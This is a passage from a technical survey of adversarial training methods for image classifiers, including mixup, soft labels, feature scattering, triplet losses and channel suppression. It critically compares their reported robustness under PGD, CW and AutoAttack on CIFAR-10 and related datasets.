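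For example, mixup with $\lambda$ = 0.7 can blend a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a truck. A colour value of 200 in the cat image and 50 in the truck image becomes 155 in the blend, and the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck". A network that gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has a cross-entropy of −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.2 = 0.84. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the network reaches by giving exactly 0.7 and 0.3. A network therefore gets a lower mixup loss if its output changes gradually between one training image and another.

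Mixup lowered a ResNet-18's test error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.6% to 4.2%. To find out why, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tried its parts separately. One part, label smoothing, moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others. With ten classes and a strength of 0.2, the true class gets 0.82 and each other class gets 0.02. The table shows each method's lowest clean error across two weight decays and, for methods that use label smoothing, several smoothing strengths.

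| Training method | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.18 |
| Label smoothing | 5.02 |
| Blended images, label of the closer image | 5.17 |
| Blended images, with label smoothing | 4.98 |
| Mixup | 4.24 |

Blending inputs or softening labels alone helps little, and combining them adds little unless the labels are mixed in the same proportions as the inputs. The gain also depends on weight decay. Mixup beats ordinary training by 1.3 points at a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ but by only 0.5 at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the value that suits PGD-AT. These results don't show that the same parts of mixup matter for robustness.

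### Three objectives that use mixing

Training with mixup alone minimises the average of $\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\tilde{t})$ and never runs an attack. It takes hardly more compute than ordinary training, so robustness from mixup alone would be attractive.

Lamb and colleagues (2019) combined mixup with PGD in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*. Their method attacks each image, then blends clean images with clean images and adversarial images with adversarial images:

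$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j),\tilde{t}\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\lambda x'_i+(1-\lambda)x'_j),\tilde{t}\big)\Big]$$

The paper's subtitle describes robust networks "without sacrificing too much accuracy", but two features of the objective favour clean accuracy even if mixing has no special benefit. First, half of the loss comes from clean images. In the logit pairing experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, using half clean images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points without any mixing. Second, blending after the attack weakens the perturbations. If one image's perturbation is +8 at some pixel and the other's is −8, an equal blend cancels them. A fair control would use the same even split of clean and adversarial images, with equally weakened perturbations but no blending across images.

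*Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, by Lee and colleagues (2020), uses only one image at a time. It takes the image's own perturbation $\delta = x'-x$, extends it by a factor $\gamma$, and picks a random point between the clean image and the extended one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+(1-\lambda)\gamma\delta),\;\lambda t^{\text{clean}}+(1-\lambda)t^{\text{vertex}}\big)\Big]$$

The vertex is the far end of the line, and its target is softer than the target at the clean end. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and the true class has a target of 1 at the clean end and 0.4 at the vertex. Halfway along the line, the image carries the original perturbation and the true class has a target of 0.7. The network thus learns to be less confident as the perturbation grows. Unlike ordinary mixup, this method doesn't use other images or their labels in the loss, so the theory of ordinary mixup doesn't apply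 to it.

### Why mixup might resist small attacks

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, argue that training with mixup approximately minimises an upper bound on the loss under a small attack.

They first replace the blended label with a single label chosen at random. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss for a label of 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck" is 0.7 times the loss for "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "truck". This equals the average loss when the blend is labelled "cat" with probability 0.7 and "truck" with probability 0.3. In effect, every image keeps its own label but moves part of the way towards another random training image. With $\alpha$ = 1 it moves a third of the way on average, because a blend is more likely to take the label of the image that contributes more to it.

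A second-order Taylor expansion around each image then turns this movement into penalties. Take a network with two classes, labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and a single score $f$. Let $p_i$ be the probability it gives to class 1, and shift the images so that their average is zero. Then

$$L_{\text{mix}}\approx L_{\text{std}}+\frac{a}{n}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}x_i+\frac{b}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb{E}_j\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(x_j-x_i)\big)^2\Big]+C$$

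Here $L_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary loss, $a$ is the average fraction of the distance moved, and $b$ is the average squared fraction. When $\alpha = 1$, $a = 1/3$ and $b = 1/6$. The sum containing $b$ penalises a score that changes steeply in the direction of other training images. The last term, $C$, contains the second derivatives of $f$, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

The sum with $a$ connects mixup to attacks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, $\nabla f(x)^{\top}x$ equals $f(x)$. If the network classifies $x_i$ correctly, $f(x_i)$ and $y_i-p_i$ have the same sign, so the image adds a positive amount:

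$$a\,|y_i-p_i|\;\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\;\|x_i\|\;|\cos_i|$$

where $\cos_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image. An attacker who may change the image by a Euclidean length of at most $\eta$ can raise the loss by about $\eta\,|y_i-p_i|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|$. The two amounts are equal when

$$\eta_i = a\,\|x_i\|\,|\cos_i|$$

Zhang, Deng and colleagues show that the second-order terms follow the same pattern, so the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under attacks of this size.

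The result covers only two classes and assumes that every training image is on the correct side of the decision boundary. It limits the loss on the training images but not on new ones. The size of the change it protects against also depends on the cosine, which training could leave very small. In a test with 100 synthetic points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from about 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several points had cosines above 0.8. With inputs scaled so that $\|x_i\|$ is about $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, a cosine of 0.06 protects against a change of only 0.02 per value.

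The argument's main limitation is that it uses the gradient at the training image. If that gradient described the loss everywhere nearby, the best attack would be a single step along it. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it exploits changes in slope that the expansion doesn't capture. Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to small attacks, which they describe as mostly single-step, and leave open whether mixup combined with adversarial training would resist PGD.

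The expansion is also accurate only for short movements, while mixup moves an image a third of the way to another one. The approximation closely matched the true mixup loss in their experiments, but these used a toy dataset of two-dimensional points. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to a method that adds noise to blended images or hidden activations. Its bound multiplies the distance moved and the noise by a small parameter, and the size of the attack it covers shrinks in proportion, so the extension still concerns small perturbations.

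### Mixup under attacks with many steps

Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, tested mixup as a baseline for their own method. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
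| Ordinary training | 92.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixup | 90.3 | 27.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 82.7 | 54.6 | 50.4 | 47.4 | 47.0 |

Mixup adds 11 points of accuracy under FGSM, as the theory predicts, and almost nothing under PGD. The original mixup paper reports the same pattern on ImageNet with a perturbation bound of 4/255. Mixup raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 9.3% to 24.8% under FGSM, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% under a ten-step version of FGSM. In top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes, the mixup network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the ten-step attack.

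Mixup's gain against FGSM came from the one-step attack missing adversarial examples that were about as close as before. Addepalli and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The average Euclidean length of that perturbation was 0.108 for ordinary training, 0.104 for mixup and 0.697 for PGD-AT.

Mixup networks also appear more robust when the adversarial examples come from another network. On ImageNet, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues made ten-step examples on one ordinary network. A second ordinary network misclassified 57.3% of them, and a mixup network misclassified 40.9%. But this may only be because perturbations made on an ordinary network work better on other ordinary networks. The CIFAR-10 results support this explanation. With FGSM examples from a network of the same architecture, accuracy was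 43.4% for mixup and 16.0% for ordinary training, a lead of 27 points. With examples from a different architecture, the scores were 42.7% and 36.1%, a lead of less than seven points.

### Does mixing or label softening do the work?

In *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023) build on Adversarial Vertex Mixup and report some of the highest scores for any method of this kind. They compute a PGD perturbation, choose a random rectangle, and make two copies of the image, one perturbed only inside the rectangle and the other only outside it. Blending the copies with weight $\lambda$ leaves a fraction $\lambda$ of the perturbation inside the rectangle and $1-\lambda$ outside. They also soften the label by an amount that depends on $\lambda$ and the rectangle's area.

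On a WRN-34-10, the method reached 93.16% clean accuracy and 80.66% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, compared with 85.83% and 50.80% for PGD-AT. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for each combination of the three ingredients tested in an ablation.

| Masking | Mixing | Soft labels | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 85.83 | 58.66 | 50.80 |
| No | No | Yes | 86.33 | 61.67 | 54.78 |
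| No | Yes | No | 89.60 | 54.75 | 44.70 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 93.97 | 74.81 | 60.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 89.92 | 56.36 | 43.72 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 93.36 | 65.80 | 42.46 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.21 | 60.14 | 49.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 93.16 | 83.35 | 80.66 |

Without soft labels, no combination matches PGD-AT's accuracy under PGD-20. This is expected because "mixing" here only shrinks the perturbation, without involving a second image. The network therefore trains on weaker attacks, which raises its clean accuracy but lowers its robustness. Friendly adversarial training has a similar effect because it stops its attack early.

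Soft labels raise the score by 4.0 points on their own, 16.3 with mixing, and 31.4 with both mixing and masking, but lower it by 1.3 points with masking only. Their effect depends heavily on how the images are altered, and neither mixing nor softening accounts for the whole gain. Under PGD-20, however, there is no gain without soft labels.

It is unclear whether that gain is real. Adachi and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. They used FGSM, PGD, transferred examples and CW-20, a 20-step attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method, which compares logits directly. They left CW-20 out of the ablation but reported it for five networks in the main results.

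| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.83 | 50.80 | 30.16 |
| PGD-AT with soft labels | 86.33 | 54.78 | 30.36 |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 94.81 | 65.01 | 54.80 |
| Masking and Mixing, WRN-28-10 | 92.09 | 63.06 | 55.04 |
| Masking and Mixing, WRN-34-10 | 93.16 | 80.66 | 56.90 |

CW-20 reduces the full method's accuracy to 56.90%, so its robust accuracy is at most that. Its lead over Adversarial Vertex Mixup shrinks from 15.7 points under PGD-20 to 2.1 under CW-20, and the gain from soft labels alone shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.2. The two Masking and Mixing networks differ by 17.6 points under PGD-20 but by 1.9 under CW-20, which suggests that the larger network's advantage came mainly from a loss surface on which PGD works badly.

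Both mixing methods still score about 25 points higher than PGD-AT under CW-20, but this comparison is also questionable because either the PGD-AT baseline or the attack was unusual. PGD-AT's score falls by 20 points when the attack changes from PGD-20 to CW-20, whereas in Croce and Hein's tests, its scores under cross-entropy and logit-based attacks differed by at most half a point.

Other results are warning signs too. The full method's accuracy barely changes between FGSM and PGD-10 (83.35% and 82.29%), and the network keeps much of its accuracy even at a bound of 32/255, four times the bound used in training. The transfer results look like a mistake, because every network's accuracy on examples made with a different network is within 0.3 points of its accuracy under the white-box PGD-20 attack. Transferred examples normally lower accuracy much less than white-box attacks do. Addepalli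 and colleagues found that PGD-AT kept about 80% accuracy on FGSM examples from other networks.

Low weight decay also weakened the baseline. Adachi and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴, and their PGD-AT network scored 52.09% under PGD-10. Pang and colleagues got almost the same score at that weight decay, and raising it to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added 4.5 points, more than soft labels alone added in the ablation. Choosing each network's checkpoint by its highest PGD-20 accuracy makes the comparison even less reliable, because it favours any epoch at which PGD happens to fail.

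Results on CIFAR-100 give little reason to expect the gains to carry over. Masking and Mixing scored higher than Adversarial Vertex Mixup under PGD-20 (29.99% against 27.05%) but lower under CW-20 (18.48% against 19.80%). Adachi and colleagues adapted the official Adversarial Vertex Mixup code to CIFAR-100, and their PGD-20 result was 11 points below the 38.49% that Lee and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10, Adachi and colleagues' version beat the published figure by nearly seven points.

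Independent AutoAttack scores would settle much of this question. The closest method that Croce and Hein re-tested is bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs labels as well as images. Adachi and colleagues, citing the original paper, list its accuracy as 57.5% under PGD-20 and 56.2% under CW-20, but a network trained with it kept less than 30% accuracy under AutoAttack. The CW-20 and AutoAttack scores may come from different networks, but they show that a CW-20 score in the mid-fifties is weak evidence of robustness.

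### How soft labels can mislead an attack

Soft labels prevent the saturated softmax described earlier, because a network needs a logit gap of only ln 41, or about 3.7, to match a target of 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of nine others. The trouble comes instead from the direction of the gradient.

Suppose a network outputs exactly those probabilities, and the attack uses cross-entropy with the ordinary hard label. The gradient with respect to the image is then

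$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=0.18\,\Big(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k\neq y}\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\Big)$$

The attack tries to raise all nine wrong logits equally, but it needs to raise only one of them above the true logit to change the answer. Suppose it can either raise one wrong logit by 4 or raise all nine by 2. Raising one gives a wrong answer with a loss of 0.93, while raising all nine leaves the answer correct but gives a higher loss of 0.96. As in Robey and colleagues' example, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore raises all nine and misses the adversarial example. This problem affects ordinary networks less when one wrong class already has a much higher probability than the other wrong classes, because that class then dominates the gradient.

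An attack that uses the smoothed target does even worse at this image because its gradient is zero. Each logit's gradient is multiplied by the output probability minus the target, and here the two are equal. A training method that gives its inner attack the soft target may therefore train on perturbations that do little damage.

Targeted attacks avoid both difficulties by choosing one wrong class at a time. AutoAttack includes such an attack, so it's a much better test of soft-label methods than PGD on cross-entropy. The example doesn't prove that this happened in Masking and Mixing, but it fits the large drop in accuracy under an attack on logit differences.

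### Label smoothing under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how soft labels affect robustness. They trained classifiers with PGD-AT at five strengths of label smoothing and changed nothing else.

| Smoothing strength | ResNet-18, PGD-10 (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
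| 0.1 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

The best setting adds 0.7 points under AutoAttack on the smaller network and 0.8 on the larger one. Clean accuracy stays within 0.2 points of the unsmoothed network's. These figures probably overstate the gains a little, since each is the best of four tries, but the gains are still larger than the run-to-run variation of about 0.1 points that Pang and colleagues measured for TRADES.

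On the WRN-34-10, PGD-10 accuracy rises up to a strength of 0.4, while AutoAttack accuracy peaks at 0.2. Anyone who tuned the strength with PGD-10 would choose 0.4 and report a gain of 1.0 points, about twice the gain under AutoAttack. The difference is small but in the direction that gradient masking would produce. Pang and colleagues recommend careful evaluation whenever a method uses label smoothing.

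Other settings also provide some of the same benefit. On a WRN-34-10 with the smooth Softplus activation, a strength of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.70% to 53.01%. On the wider WRN-34-20, the same strength made no measurable difference, and a strength of 0.2 lowered accuracy by a quarter of a point. Two faster forms of adversarial training gained 0.4 and 0.3 points.

Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating confidence. An adversarially trained network is right on only 80 to 85% of clean images, so a target of 100% certainty trains it to be more confident than its accuracy justifies. This is plausible, though no experiment in the paper isolates calibration from the other effects of a softer target. They add that label smoothing with ordinary training does not stop adaptive attacks. A gain below one point can't explain a jump of 16 or 31 points under PGD-20,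 even though Adachi and colleagues smoothed much more heavily, drawing the strength uniformly between 0 and 1.

### CutMix and the role of weight averaging

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, so every pixel comes from a single photograph. Kim, Choo and Song (2020), in *Puzzle Mix*, write it in the same form as mixup:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-B)\odot x_0+B\odot x_1,\qquad \tilde{t}=(1-\lambda)t_0+\lambda t_1$$

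Here $B$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the rectangle's share of the image. A 16 × 16 patch of a truck pasted into a 32 × 32 photograph of a cat covers a quarter of it, so the target is 0.75 "cat" and 0.25 "truck". The label can be misleading if the patch shows only sky or covers the cat's head. Puzzle Mix is designed to prevent this by using gradients to find the important regions of both images and arranging them so that they stay visible.

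Puzzle Mix already computes those gradients, so it can add single-step adversarial examples to training without extra computation. Kim and colleagues report better robustness than earlier mixup methods. A comparison would have to give every method the same adversarial examples to show that the gain comes from how Puzzle Mix arranges the images.

In early work on augmentation in adversarial training, Rice and colleagues found that cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image, did no better than early stopping. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found that CutMix and similar augmentations raise robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights. This is better evidence for mixing across images than the vertex methods' PGD-20 scores, but the result is for augmentation and weight averaging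 used together. Determining how much CutMix contributes requires comparing four networks trained identically except for these two changes: one with neither, one with CutMix alone, one with weight averaging alone, and one with both.

CutMix also softens the label when the two images belong to different classes. Pasting patches only between images of the same class would keep the hard label and show the effect of mixing images alone. The 2026 method of Wang, Ye and colleagues blends two copies of one photograph, which share a label, but it also changes other parts of training, so its reported gains can't be attributed to mixing alone.

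## What do changes to internal features contribute?

Mixup and soft labels change what enters the network and what its output has to match. Other methods act on the values in between. A feature is a value that a hidden layer computes from the image. In a convolutional network, features form channels, each a grid recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The network's final linear layer turns the last hidden layer's feature vector $h$ into logits, so the gap between the true class $y$ and a rival $k$ is

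$$z_y-z_k=(w_y-w_k)^{\top}h+b_y-b_k$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of that layer. Only movement of $h$ along the direction $w_y-w_k$ changes this gap. A perturbation can move the features a long way in other directions and leave the answer intact, or move them a short way in this direction and change it.

Researchers use features in three ways. They choose the training perturbation by how far it moves the features, add a penalty on the features to the loss, or insert a layer that alters the features whenever the network runs.

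### Perturbing a whole batch without labels

PGD-AT perturbs each image separately and uses its label. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, replaced this attack with one that ignores labels and perturbs a batch of images together. They define the cost $c$ between a clean and a perturbed image as one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. Their feature extractor includes everything up to the softmax, so these "features" are really the logits. The attack maximises the optimal transport distance between the clean and perturbed batches, which is the cheapest way of matching one to the other:

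$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c(x_i,x'_j),\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=\sum_i T_{ij}=\frac1n,\quad T_{ij}\ge 0$$

For example, suppose a batch contains a cat and a truck, and the perturbations have given each image features close to the other's. Matching each clean image with its own perturbed version gives feature differences of 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.45. Matching the clean cat with the perturbed truck, and the clean truck with the perturbed cat, gives differences of 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The distance is the lower average, 0.15. Swapping the two images' features completely would reduce the distance to zero, although the network would then misclassify both images.

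The attack starts from a random point and takes a single step of the full perturbation size. The network then trains on the perturbed images with cross-entropy and label smoothing of 0.5. Zhang and Wang argue that label-guided attacks push images towards the current decision boundary and distort the structure of the data. Such attacks can also cause label leaking, in which the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation. Matching across a batch is meant to avoid both problems and give more varied training images.

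The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for a Wide ResNet. CW-100 is 100 steps of PGD on a loss that compares logits. The last four networks differ only in how their training images were perturbed.

| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT baseline | 85.7 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Guided by the label | 86.9 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
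| Feature distance, each image matched to itself | 87.4 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Feature distance, optimal transport | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

Feature Scattering's accuracy was 25.6 points higher than PGD-AT's under PGD-20. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released Feature Scattering network, its accuracy was 36.64%, 7.4 points lower than the PGD-AT network's 44.04% in the same tests.

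The original results already suggested that Feature Scattering's robustness was overestimated. PGD-AT had about the same accuracy under PGD-100 and CW-100, but Feature Scattering's accuracy was eight points lower under CW-100, which uses a different loss. On SVHN, its accuracy fell from 62.9% under PGD-20 to 52.0% under PGD-100, so 20 steps were far too few. Its lead over PGD-AT on SVHN shrank from 15 points under PGD-20 to 3.5 under CW-100. Transferred examples, however, were much weaker than the white-box attacks, which Zhang and Wang took as evidence that the network had not found a degenerate solution.

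Much of the apparent gain appeared without the feature distance. The label-guided version scored 11 points above the PGD-AT baseline under PGD-20, but it also differed from that baseline in label smoothing, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Training on random noise gave 29.9%, compared with zero for an ordinary network. Noise offers little protection against a real attack, so the heavy label smoothing probably made PGD less effective. Zhang and Wang concluded from the table that feature scattering was the main source of robustness. Optimal transport added 13 points to the PGD-20 score, but the ablation relied on the same attacks that had overestimated the full method's robustness.

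### Why a label-directed attack finds what this training misses

A large change in the features can leave the network no closer to a wrong answer. The table compares two possible perturbations of an image, with the image's true class listed first.

| | Clean image | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 3, 3 | 3.4, 3.6, 0 |
| Cosine distance from the clean logits | 0 | 0.143 | 0.014 |
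| KL divergence from the clean output | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy with the true label | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cosine distance selects A, so the network trains only on A. An attack guided by the label selects B. AutoAttack's targeted attack is an even harder test.

Ignoring labels is not always this harmful. The attack in TRADES also ignores them, but its KL divergence gives most weight to the classes the network already favours and rates A and B almost equally. Feature Scattering also used a single attack step and heavily smoothed labels, either of which could have contributed to its failure under AutoAttack.

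### Attacking through the hidden layers

A method that constrains only some layers may leave others exposed. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks trained with PGD-AT remain highly vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden activations. An attacker can change only the pixels, however, and may be unable to produce the harmful activations. The paper also introduces Latent Attack, which exploits the weakness of hidden layers within the usual pixel bound and performs about as well as PGD.

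LAFEAT, an attack by Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), uses hidden layers more directly. The attacker freezes the network and trains a small linear classifier on the features from each of several hidden layers. The attack then follows the gradient of a weighted sum of these classifiers' losses and the network's own loss. It succeeds only if the network's final prediction changes.

This makes LAFEAT a useful test of feature-level defences. If a penalty or an inserted layer has made the final loss hard to maximise using gradients, the attack can use the added classifiers to get gradients from earlier layers that the defence may not have affected. If the attack still does no better than AutoAttack, the defence's score is less likely to be due to gradient masking near the output.

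### Pulling features towards the right class

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, started from plots of the last hidden layer. In these plots, attacks moved images away from their true class and into the region occupied by the false one. They added a triplet loss, which compares three images, to counteract this movement:

$$L_{\text{trip}}=\max\big(0,\;D(h(x'_a),h(x_p))-D(h(x'_a),h(x_n))+\alpha\big)$$

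The anchor $x'_a$ is an adversarial image, the positive $x_p$ is a clean image of the same class, and the negative $x_n$ is a clean image of another class. $D$ is an angular distance and $\alpha$ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.1, an anchor that is 0.3 from the positive and 0.2 from the negative gives a loss of 0.2. Once the distances become 0.1 and 0.4, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

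Most negatives are already far from the anchor and contribute nothing to training, so Mao and colleagues used the negative closest to the anchor within a small batch. The full objective is cross-entropy on the adversarial image plus the triplet loss and a small penalty on feature size. The attack is ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, so the method, unlike Feature Scattering, still trains on label-directed perturbations.

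The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The AutoAttack scores come from Croce and Hein's tests, where both networks had the same clean accuracy as in the table.

| | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20 with 20 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.14 | 45.72 | 45.21 | 44.04 |
| Logit pairing | 89.79 | 48.50 | 45.98 | Not reported |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.02 | 49.94 | 45.55 | Not reported |
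| Triplet loss, nearest negative | 86.21 | 51.59 | 50.03 | 47.41 |

The gain over PGD-AT falls from 5.9 points under PGD-20 to 4.8 with restarts and 3.4 under AutoAttack, so more than half of it remains, unlike the gain from Feature Scattering. Mao and colleagues also used the same architecture and training settings as Mądry and colleagues. But robust overfitting probably weakened the PGD-AT baseline, so a penalty that only delayed overfitting would also produce a gain. Pang and colleagues got a gain of about the same size under AutoAttack by raising weight decay alone.

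The gain from the triplet loss was also smaller in other settings. On a small convolutional network, it was only 0.55 points under PGD-20. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 1.3 points, and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

The triplet loss moved the features in the intended direction. Mao and colleagues measured the distance from misclassified adversarial images to clean images of the false class, and divided it by the average distance between clean images within that class. At the usual bound on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 1.053 for PGD-AT and 1.093 for the triplet loss. A nearest-neighbour classifier was also more accurate under attack when it used the triplet-loss features (51.74%) than when it used the PGD-AT features (47.46%).

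Neither measurement shows that greater separation caused the robustness. Logit pairing had a lower ratio than PGD-AT but higher accuracy under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplet loss was more accurate than PGD-AT, although their ratios hardly differed. The nearest-neighbour score mostly repeats the robust accuracy result, because the network's own classifier uses the same features.

Changing only how the triplet term's negatives (images from other classes) are chosen gives better evidence of what causes the robustness gain. With random negatives, the gain nearly disappeared under PGD with 20 restarts, but almost all of it remained with the nearest negatives. This suggests that separating an adversarial image from the nearest images of other classes matters, and that adding a triplet term alone is not enough. An AutoAttack score for the random version would strengthen this evidence.

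Other penalties constrain relations between images. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) penalises differences between two tables of similarities between feature vectors, one for the clean images and one for their adversarial versions. Matching these tables doesn't determine the features themselves. If an attack applied the same rotation to every feature vector, all the similarities would stay the same, but the final layer could classify the images differently. The method therefore still needs a classification loss.

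### Suppressing channels and smoothing features

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), by Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), changes the network itself. Bai and colleagues observed that adversarial images activate channels more evenly than clean images do, including channels that matter little for the true class. CAS averages each channel over its positions and feeds the averages to a small auxiliary classifier with weights $M$. It then multiplies each channel $z_c$ by its weight for one class:

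$$\tilde{z}_c = M_{c,k}\,z_c$$

During training, $k$ is the true class, and the loss includes the auxiliary classifier's cross-entropy in addition to the usual loss. At test time the true class is unknown, so $k$ is the auxiliary classifier's prediction. An attacker who fools the auxiliary classifier can therefore make the layer emphasise the wrong class's channels. The choice of $k$ is a discrete step, so the attacker can't use the ordinary gradient to work out how to change it.

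Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, retrained CAS as a baseline for their own method. On a ResNet-18, CAS raised PGD-AT's accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.12% to 50.02% but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 43.40%. In all six comparisons on CIFAR-10, which also covered TRADES, MART and a Wide ResNet, CAS lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The researchers were evaluating a competitor to their own method, but they used the official code and recommended settings.

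*CIFS* (2021) describes a method similar to CAS that selects channels by their estimated importance. In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, it showed the same pattern as CAS, gaining 2.2 points under PGD-20 but losing 0.6 under AutoAttack.

Feature denoising, by Xie and colleagues (2019), smooths features instead of selecting channels. For each position, its main layer computes a weighted average of the features at all positions, giving more weight to similar features. The result passes through a convolution and is added to the original features. The idea is that small pixel changes appear as noise in the hidden layers, which averaging removes. A fair test has to train the same network with and without these layers, since they also add parameters and computation.

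### Amplifying and attenuating activations

The method that Gonçalves and colleagues propose, A3, rescales channels without switching any of them off completely. It averages each channel over its positions, applies a learned linear map and produces a mask value $m_c$ for each channel, usually close to 0 or 1. Let $s_1$ be the total size of all activations and $s_2$ the total for the masked channels, those with $m_c$ near 1. The layer computes

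$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)},\qquad r_c=f\,m_c+(1-f)(1-m_c)$$

and then multiplies each channel by $1-r_c$ to attenuate it or by $1+r_c$ to amplify it. If $s_1$ is 1,000 and $s_2$ is 100, $f$ is 0.67. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.33 and the others by 0.67, while amplification multiplies them by 1.67 and 1.33. The network uses attenuation at test time and amplification only during training.

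Two extra losses use the amplified version as a negative example. A ranking loss penalizes the network whenever the attenuated output on an adversarial image has a higher cross-entropy than the amplified output. A contrastive loss draws the attenuated logits for clean and adversarial images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the gain to the network learning which activations carry harmful signals and then reducing them.

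Added to PGD-AT on a ResNet-18, A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Their ablations help to explain the difference.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| PGD-AT with A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |
| Same network, rescaling switched off at test time | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Linear formula for $f$ | 84.12 | 51.95 | 46.85 |
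| Mask forced to exactly 0 or 1 | 83.93 | 52.23 | 46.83 |
| No contrastive loss | 83.57 | 58.02 | 46.70 |
| No ranking loss | 83.49 | 51.41 | 45.41 |
| Ranking loss replaced by extra cross-entropy | 84.05 | 53.50 | 46.73 |

The third row separates the effect of training from the effect of rescaling features at test time. With rescaling off, the trained network still scores 2.4 points higher than PGD-AT under both attacks. Turning it on adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the benefit of rescaling measured with PGD-20 therefore disappears under AutoAttack, which is the stronger test, and most of the remaining gain comes from A3's changes to the weights.

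The other ablations show the same imbalance. Replacing the logarithmic formula with a linear one lowers accuracy by 6.7 points under PGD-20 but by 0.4 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues present the 6.7-point drop as evidence for their formula. Removing the ranking loss has a larger effect under AutoAttack, lowering accuracy by 1.9 points, but an extra cross-entropy term in its place recovers 1.3 of those points.

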